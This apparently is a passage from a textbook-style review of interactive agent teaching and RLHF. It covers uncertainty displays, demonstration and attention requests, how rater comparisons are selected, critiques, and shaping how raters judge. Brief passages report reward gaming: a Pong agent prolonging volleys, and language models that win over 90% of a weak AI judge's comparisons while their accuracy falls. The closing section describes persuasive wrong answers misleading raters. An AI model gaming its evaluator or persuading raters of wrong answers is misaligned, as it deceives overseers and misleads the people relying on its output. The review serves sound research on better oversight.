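A display lets trainers adjust to a particular agent as it learns. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues tested two displays with 51 people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris for up to a week. One group saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty about each move, a second saw how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a control group saw only the game.

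The researchers defined uncertainty as the distance from the current situation to the three nearest situations that had already received feedback:

$$U=0.55\,d_1+0.30\,d_2+0.15\,d_3$$

Suppose these distances are 2, 4 and 10, so $U$ is 3.8. If the trainer presses a key, the current situation joins the list at distance 0, the three smallest distances become 0, 2 and 4, and $U$ falls to 1.2. It falls by this amount whether the trainer's judgement was right or wrong.

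People who saw the uncertainty graph gave 3.9 times more feedback than the control group, and people who saw the performance graph gave 1.7 times more. But agents whose trainers saw the uncertainty graph ended up clearing an average of 645 lines per game, compared with 927 in the control group and 1,242 with the performance graph. Neither difference from the control group was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the uncertainty graph did harm, but the large increase in feedback brought no visible benefit.

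For the first 300 moves, all three groups gave feedback in similar situations. After that, people with the performance graph concentrated on fairly level stacks of blocks, while those with the uncertainty graph responded to a much wider range of stacks, including ones that rose in the middle. Within the uncertainty group, people whose feedback was more focused trained better agents.

Li and colleagues suspected that some trainers were pressing keys just to shrink the bar. To test this, they added random praise and punishment to the control group's records at moments when the trainer had given no feedback. When they did this at 25% of those moments, the simulated agents had about the same average uncertainty and final score as the real agents in the uncertainty group. This supports their suspicion, but other changes in feedback might produce the same averages.

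The researchers conclude that "you get what you measure". A better measure of uncertainty might help, because the one they used rewarded any keypress in an unfamiliar situation. The performance graph had the advantage that trainers could improve it only by improving the agent.

### Displaying the agent's next guess

In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang and colleagues tried a more specific display. When the trainer picks up an object to sort, the agent indicates the bin where it expects the object to go, moving faster the more confident it is. The trainer then puts the object in the right bin, and this placement serves as the demonstration.

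The researchers first modelled a teacher who uses these signals to track the agent's beliefs. The teacher knows how the agent updates but not what it believed at the start. In simplified form, leaving out the speed of the signal, the teacher calculates

$$P(b_1\mid x,a)\;\propto\;\sum_{b_0}P(b_0)\,P(x\mid b_0)\,P(b_1\mid b_0,a)$$

where $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the agent's possible beliefs before and after the demonstration, $x$ is the bin it indicated, and $a$ is the bin the teacher used. The teacher then picks the next example that should improve the agent's performance most.

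Suppose there are three bins, and the teacher thinks the agent is equally likely to have no preference or to strongly prefer the nearest bin. An agent with no preference would indicate the nearest bin a third of the time, and an agent that prefers it would do so 90% of the time. If the agent indicates the nearest bin, the probability that it prefers that bin rises from 50% to 73%. The teacher should then choose objects whose correct bin is not the nearest.

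In simulations, the signals led to better lessons only when the agent started with mistaken beliefs that examples could correct. When the agent lacked a necessary feature, or learned a separate rule for each bin, no lesson could succeed. In those cases, the signals only helped the teacher estimate the agent's performance and see when more examples were pointless. The more sophisticated simulated teacher also had an advantage that people lack, because its list of possibilities always included the true description of the agent.

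Results were similar for the 87 people described earlier. Seeing the guesses helped them teach agents that preferred the nearest bin, but made no difference with agents that began with no preference. When the agent had no feature for shape, seeing the guesses reduced its final performance. People noticed that the agent kept getting the shape rule wrong and gave more examples of that rule, which could not help. They did, however, end up with a more accurate view of what the agent could do.

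Everyone taught without the display first, so practice might explain some of the improvement. A smaller experiment with a physical robot makes this less likely. Seventeen students taught a robot that looked towards the bin it expected them to use, but the researchers didn't explain the gaze. Nine students understood it, and their robots learned more than in the round without gaze. The other eight thought the robot was checking where the object had come from or nodding in acknowledgement. Their robots did not improve, even though these students had had the same practice.

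Hardly anyone noticed that the robot's head moved at different speeds to show confidence. In the online study, too, varying the speed made no significant difference to how well people taught. Trainers evidently need an explanation of what a signal means. They used the simplest part of this one, the guess itself.

### Requests for a demonstration from a particular start

A trainer who sees the agent's guesses still has to work out what to teach next. EARLY, an algorithm by Hou and Eiben (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, makes that choice for the trainer. After each attempt at the task, the agent averages the size of its prediction errors:

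$$u=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\delta_t|$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\delta_t$ is the error at step $t$, calculated much as it is in Q-learning. The agent stores its last 20 attempts. If the latest attempt's error is among the largest of these (roughly the top third in the simplest task), the agent requests a complete demonstration from the starting point with the largest error.

Eighteen people each gave 60 joystick demonstrations with EARLY, another 60 from starting points they chose themselves, and a similar amount under a system that repeatedly handed them control for a few moves. The agent needed about 54,000 steps of practice to master the task with EARLY, 93,000 when people chose the starts, and 69,000 with the handovers. EARLY took less than half as much of people's time as when they chose the starts, and the handovers took the most. People also rated EARLY's mental demand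 about half as high as that of choosing the starts.

The savings in time and mental effort are easier to interpret than the faster learning, because the agents that learned from people's own choices used a different learning algorithm. Still, people's descriptions of their choices suggest room for improvement. Fourteen of the 18 spread their starting points evenly, picked them at random, or did one and then the other. Only four looked for places with several equally good routes, which is close to what Cakmak and Lopes recommend.

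EARLY's requests can jump from one part of the task to another, which makes them hard to understand. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou and Eiben, 2025) therefore puts the requests in order of difficulty. The agent requests one full demonstration, then demonstrations that start close to the goal, and gradually moves the start further away.

In a study, 26 people taught a simulated arm to push a cube round an obstacle. They spent about 60% less time on these ordered requests than on EARLY's, and the median number of failed attempts fell from 11 to five. Some of this saving arises simply because demonstrations that start near the goal are shorter and easier.

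People also learned something about teaching from the ordered requests. Eight of the 13 people who received them noticed that they progressed from easy to hard, and seven said they used this order when they could choose again. Only one of the 13 people who worked with EARLY realised that it asked about places where it was uncertain. When people later chose their own starting points, the resulting robots had a median success rate of 90% after ordered requests and zero after EARLY. On a new task with a second obstacle, the medians were 45% after ordered requests and zero after EARLY.

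These last figures exaggerate the effect on people, because the researchers trained each group's robots with the algorithm that group had worked with. The change within each group is a fairer test. The median success rate rose by 15 percentage points after ordered requests and did not rise after EARLY. But better teaching is hard to detect with an algorithm that usually fails at the task.

### Requests for attention

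A trainer with other work to do also has to decide when to watch. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, describe a robot, running an algorithm called Active AMPS, that calls its trainer over when two conditions hold. At least $t$ actions must have passed since its last request, and no action in the present state may have received more praise than punishment. The robot treats each judgement as 90% reliable. If an action has received $\Delta$ more praises than punishments, the probability that it is good is

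$$\frac{0.9^{\Delta}}{0.9^{\Delta}+0.1^{\Delta}}$$

A single instance of praise gives 90%, and the robot then stops asking in that state. Between visits, it prefers actions that the trainer has approved. While the trainer is watching, it also tries actions that the trainer hasn't seen.

In simulation, a robot using this rule needed attention for about 19 actions over 100 attempts at sorting cups. A robot that asked at fixed intervals needed it for 185 actions and learned more slowly. The researchers then asked 12 people to divide their time between teaching a real robot and copying out words.

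| Who decided when the trainer watched | Actions that received feedback | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer | 5.8 | 77 |
| The robot, at fixed intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| The robot, using both conditions | 3.0 | 136 |

People copied more mainly because they no longer had to decide when to watch. Choosing the moments well added only another 16 words. The robots learned equally well in all three conditions, but each took only 12 actions per session and had already had 47 actions of training, so the test was too short to show whether giving the robots less attention would eventually harm their learning.

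### What a request can leave out

An agent uses its own beliefs to choose its requests, so it won't ask for help with problems it can't detect. Suppose the cleaning robot from the first section used EARLY's measure of uncertainty. All its Q-values start at zero, and it receives no reward until it reaches dirt or the exit. If it starts in a distant corner and wanders without finding either, its prediction error is zero at every step. The measure therefore shows no uncertainty about the corner, even though the robot most needs help there. Hou and Eiben avoid this problem in their tasks by penalizing the agent for every step, but they warn that an agent stuck with a poor policy may misjudge its uncertainty and waste requests.

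The rule in Active AMPS has a different weakness. If the trainer praises a wrong action by mistake, the robot stops asking for attention in that state. A trainer who was free to watch might see the robot repeat the error, but one who comes only when called may not.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to find gaps that the trainer has left. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup and concentrates on keeping it upright. The cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. A standard inverse reinforcement learning agent concludes that the distance doesn't matter, although the person may simply have been too busy to control it. To separate these explanations, the researchers give each feature its own reliability $\beta_i$:

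$$P(\tau\mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,w_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the demonstration, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is its total for feature $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature in the true reward. If $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $w_i$ makes the demonstration equally likely, so the agent should not change its estimate of $w_i$ based on the demonstration.

The robot compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations that either pursue or ignore that feature. Suppose the observed variation in distance to a laptop is six times as likely if the person ignored that distance as if they controlled it, and the two explanations started out equally likely. The probability that the person ignored the distance is then 86%. The robot says it is uncertain how to handle this distance and asks for more demonstrations with this in mind.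 In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such explanations than with no guidance or after watching the robot.

The robot can ask only about features on a list it already has, which a language model helps narrow to those relevant to the task. If nobody has listed the distance to the laptop, the robot can't detect that this feature is missing. It may also miss a listed feature that hardly varies across the demonstrations. If the laptop always stands at the far end of the table, every demonstration passes it at a similar distance, and the robot has no obvious reason to ask about it.

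A trainer who can see the agent's behaviour may notice such omissions. The people who watched virtual agents guess wrongly about shape could tell that something was missing, though no example could fix it. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people can become frustrated and disengaged when a robot controls the lesson. An agent that makes requests should therefore also let the trainer give demonstrations it didn't ask for.

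### Comparing the evidence

Practice with corrections has the strongest evidence of improving what people choose to teach. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, both groups practised equally often and taught the same kind of agent, and the researchers judged them by how well their robots performed. The group trained with cues still had an advantage two months after the cues were removed. However, the groups were small, the study used a single robot, and experts had to specify the cues. Participants also learned to teach only an agent that copies movements. For agents that infer rewards from demonstrations, the only evidence is of a more modest benefit from Cakmak and Lopes's written advice.

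Requests have the best evidence of saving the trainer's time, but this depends on how the agent asks. EARLY took less time than letting people choose their own starting points, and Active AMPS left people more time for other work. However, the repeated handovers took longer than free choice. The effect of requests on learning is less certain because the comparisons often changed the algorithm too, or ended too soon. Displays had the least consistent results, which depended on what they showed and whether people understood it. None of these experiments compared advice, displays and requests with the same agent.

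The best choice also depends on how much teaching a person will do. Ninety practice demonstrations are reasonable for someone who will train robots every week. Someone who wants to teach a household robot one task would spend longer learning to teach than teaching, and would probably do better with a robot that asks for what it needs.

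## Who chooses what is taught when people train language models?

The owner of a household robot can at least choose where to start a demonstration. Most people who train language models have less say. They work as *raters*, who read two answers to a question and pick the better one. Someone else, or a program, decides what they compare.

### Four choices behind each label

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a three-part system that collects preferences, trains a reward model and optimises a policy. The agent is a language model, and its policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ gives the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually a model that has already learned from example answers.

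First, a program takes a prompt from a collection, the model writes two or more answers, and a rater picks the better of two. Second, the developer fits a reward model $r(x,y)$, a network that scores answers, by assuming that raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

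The second term penalises the model for moving far from $\pi_0$, where the reward model's scores may be wrong. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common shortcut, does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using $\pi_0$ as the baseline.

| Choice | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Earlier users write it, and the developer selects it |
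| The pair of answers | The model writes them, and the developer's program picks two |
| The form of the response | The developer |
| The label | The rater |

Each label is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit. Two hundred thousand labels therefore carry at most 25 kilobytes, about the size of a short story in plain text.

The rater also can't choose which qualities a comparison tests. Suppose both answers cite the same invented study, which the rater would penalise by $c$, and their other qualities are worth $a_1$ and $a_2$. The difference in reward is $(a_1-c)-(a_2-c)=a_1-a_2$. The penalty cancels, so the label gives no information about whether the rater minds invented studies. A trainer who could choose the answers would pair one that has the false citation with one that doesn't, but a rater has to wait until such a pair turns up.

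### Selecting comparisons by disagreement

If the rater can't choose an informative comparison, a program can try to choose one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, before the method spread to language models. People compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most.

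Disagreement between reward models is different from agreement that a contest is close. Suppose three reward models give the first clip probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of winning. The average is 0.5, so the answer carries one bit. But an average of 0.65 bits of uncertainty would remain even if the program had identified the right model, so the expected information gain about the models is 0.35 bits. If all three models give a probability of 0.5, the answer still carries one bit, but the gain is zero because the models agree.

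The agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks after 700 human comparisons per task. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, though nobody had written a reward function for that task. Selecting pairs by disagreement had mixed results, and did worse than random selection on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be to the agent.

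The timing of the comparisons made a clearer difference. When people compared clips only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same volley going indefinitely.

### Label savings with language models

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to a language model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, which make 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the winner of each pair, and the program selects the pair on which the predictions vary most for feedback. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

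With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched one that had learned from 200,000 labels collected in advance. The researchers extrapolate that a million labels could eventually match a billion, but they did not test this. Choosing which pairs to label accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels, because a version that updated its models as labels arrived but picked pairs at random also did much better than the system with labels collected in advance. A larger model trained on human preferences, rather than a person, supplied the labels and also evaluated the results.

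Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a program that picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers that the model scored furthest apart. With models of up to seven billion parameters and AI judges, this active selection did not consistently beat choosing pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It helped mainly when training was fragile. With one small model and one judge, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it unchanged.

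The two studies used different rules, so they don't directly contradict each other. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which did not use disagreement between reward models. They suggest that answers freshly sampled from a capable model are already varied and relevant enough for a model to learn well from random pairs.

### When a predictable label comes from a useful pair

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared rules for selecting pairs of answers from 30 language models. An AI judge labelled the chosen pairs, and the researchers used each set to train a language model by DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the untrained starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

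| How the program chose the pair | Language model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| High and low random draws of plausible scores (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large model against a small one (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons trained a worse language model than choosing pairs at random. It trained a slightly better reward model, but the difference was within what the researchers treat as noise. The two rules that selected for a large gap in quality worked well for both models. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better language model than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full set without active selection. The rules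 reduce only the number of labels needed, because the program still had 30 models answer every prompt.

DeltaQwen had the best average score for the language model without using any labels. It always counts the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion. A judge's label on such a pair would carry little information because it is so predictable. But DPO also trains the model on the wording of both answers, and a clear contrast shows it what to move towards and away from. Nearly all of what the model learns here therefore comes from the choice of pair. However, DeltaQwen's lead came largely from one of the four tests, and the method did poorly with two other training algorithms and at training reward models.

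Oh and colleagues' rule also favoured large gaps, but it brought no gain. This may be because their answers all came from the model in training, so even the widest gap may have been small. Answers from 30 models of very different ability contrast much more strongly.

Which pairs are useful also depends on the learner. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that two language models trained on the same three sets of comparisons performed markedly differently across the sets. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) apply the principle of judging a question by policy loss to language models, choosing pairs by their expected effect on the final policy. Their rule favours comparisons that help estimate the parameters on which the policy's performance depends. They prove that this criterion governs both how well DPO can do with a given number of labels and how badly it can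 fail. In their experiments, the rule consistently needed fewer labels than common selection rules.

A program can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each rater $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$. Suppose the true rewards of two answers differ by 1, and each answer is equally likely to be the better one. A rater with $\beta_j=3$ picks the better answer 95% of the time, so each label provides about 0.72 bits of information about which answer is better. A rater with $\beta_j=0.2$ picks it 55% of the time and provides less than 0.01 bits per label, so it would take more than a hundred of this rater's labels to provide as much information as one from the first. But a program that always asks the most consistent raters may learn only what those people want.

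### Critiques, rewrites and prompts

In all these systems, the rater only chooses between two answers. A written critique lets the trainer decide what to comment on. If a mistake is equally likely to be in any of 16 sentences, a comment that identifies the right one carries 4 bits of information, and it can carry more by explaining the mistake. The trainer can also point out a flaw that both answers share.

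Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, collected critiques and rewrites from more than 7,000 people. For each answer, three to five people each wrote 50 to 250 words about how helpful it was. Other people then rewrote the answer, but they had to follow the critiques, so they chose only how to make the improvements the critics wanted. Early on, some editors instead changed what they personally thought was wrong, and the researchers had those tasks redone.

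The researchers trained one model to write critiques like these and another to revise answers using them. Adding both to a 70-billion-parameter model raised its score on a set of hard prompts from 62.4 to 74.8, and adding them to a stronger model raised its score from 85.0 to 87.0. People who compared the stronger model's original answers with those from an expanded version of the system preferred the expanded version on 16 of 44 prompts and the original on 7, and saw little difference on the other 21.

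Wang and colleagues tested whether the critiques mattered by training another editing model on the same rewrites without them. On hard prompts it scored 84.5, compared with 86.4 for the equivalent model with critiques and 85.0 with no editing. The margins of error overlap, and on easy prompts the model without critiques did better. Specific criticism may therefore be worth the effort mainly on hard problems. The study doesn't show whether spending the same hours on comparisons would have taught more.

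Like a robot taking advice, a language model needs a way to turn a critique into changes in its policy. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer a question, read a critique and try again. Rewarding both attempts in the usual way hardly improved the first attempt, because the model learned to use critiques that would not be there later. The researchers therefore tried two other methods: training the model to produce its improved second answer straight away, and training it to predict the critique.

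On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 37% accuracy on the first attempt, while the two methods reached 80% and 88%. On a set of mathematics problems, the gains were much smaller, from 53% to 55% and 57%. The first method did worse when the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. A far larger language model wrote the critiques, so the results show how much a model can learn from an expert critic. A human critic may be vaguer or wrong.

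Trainers have the most control when they can write the prompts and steer the conversation. A trainer who suspects that a model invents sources could ask about an obscure topic, request references and then press for page numbers. This resembles choosing where a demonstration starts, because the trainer puts the agent in a situation where its mistake will show.

There is much less evidence about how well it works to have a human trainer look for a model's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues took their prompts from users' existing conversations with ChatGPT, so their annotators judged weaknesses that other people had happened to find. Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both leave the choice of prompts to future work, even when a program would do the choosing. It is therefore hard to compare the gain from a human trainer's search with the savings from selecting pairs.

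### Teaching raters to answer as the algorithm expects

A developer can also change how raters choose. An agent that misunderstands its trainer's habits can learn the wrong lesson, and the usual remedy is to model the trainer better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to make people fit the model the algorithm already had.

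They worked with short clips of a delivery vehicle in a grid. Most algorithms assume that people compare clips by *partial return*, the total reward within each clip. An alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones. The two measures can rank clips differently. Suppose the vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which is ten moves away. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, for a partial return of −2. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal, for −3. The first clip has the higher partial return, but it leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal, able to finish with at most 35 points. After the second clip, the vehicle can still reach 40. The first clip therefore has a regret of 5 and the second has none.

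The researchers taught all participants the true rewards so that they could check the results. They tried three ways to influence how people compared clips: showing each clip's partial return or regret beside it, training people to calculate one of these measures, or changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

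| Intervention | People per group | Preferences closer to partial return? | Preferences closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In most cases, the algorithm also learned a better reward function from the influenced group than from the control group. The exception was training people in partial return, which made their answers fit the assumed model much better but led the agent to learn worse rewards, perhaps because different reward functions could explain the same answers. A label that fits the algorithm's assumptions is therefore not necessarily useful.

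Such methods may distort what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the methods change only how people express their preferences, since the rewards stay the same. This is true in their experiment because the researchers assigned the rewards. A person judging a language model's answer has no assigned reward, so nobody could tell whether new instructions had made the label clearer or replaced the rater's opinion with the developer's.

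Two of their own results strengthen the objection. In the different task, the regret model already fitted the control group better than the partial return model fitted people trained to use it, so that training pushed people away from their natural way of judging. In a version of the task with random events, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly encouraged another. The researchers also cite findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know they are training a system.

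A developer could reduce the risk by asking people more than one question and recording the answers to each separately. In the paper's lottery example, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. Both judgments are correct, and an algorithm could learn from both if it had a record of which question people had answered. Most language models still learn from comparisons of single responses, where the two ways of judging mostly agree, so asking separate questions matters most for long conversations and tasks.

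### When the model knows more than the trainer

Unlike an ideal trainer, a person who rates a language model's code or mathematics may not know the right answer, in which case the label shows which answer looked better. If raters pick the correct one of two answers only 60% of the time, adding more raters makes the majority more reliable, as long as their errors are independent. But when the wrong answer is more persuasive and raters pick the correct one only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of 101 independent raters would then choose the wrong answer about 98% of the time.

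Selecting comparisons on which the reward models disagree could add to the problem, because these may also be the hardest for people to judge. Pairs of answers with a large gap in quality are easier to judge, but they can't teach a model to tell an excellent answer from a nearly excellent one.

There is little direct evidence about how well people judge current models, partly because recent experiments avoid using people. Asghari and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all relied on AI feedback. Wang and colleagues did use people, and their precautions suggest how hard judging the models had become. They required relevant qualifications for science and programming tasks and allowed raters to check facts online. A rater who disagreed sharply with the others tended to be mistaken, so the researchers kept only the three critiques that agreed best.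 This removes careless errors, but it would also remove the critique of a lone expert who noticed a flaw the others missed.

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, where the judges were programs, models trained with the weakest judge often won more than 90% of its comparisons against their starting versions, while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten points in some runs. A human trainer who relied only on preferences would have the same difficulty noticing the decline.

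A trainer who is less knowledgeable than the model can still supply information it lacks, such as what the answer is for and which risks are acceptable. It therefore makes sense to use tests for factual checks where they exist and ask people about the rest. Asghari and colleagues suggest that the model could help frame comparisons that no test can settle, for example by generating a reason to prefer one answer, which the trainer then checks. Someone who can't follow a long argument may be able to check one alleged error in it. But the model's output would then also determine what the trainer looks at, and it might contain the most convincing reason instead of the most important one. The researchers propose this as future work and have not tested it.
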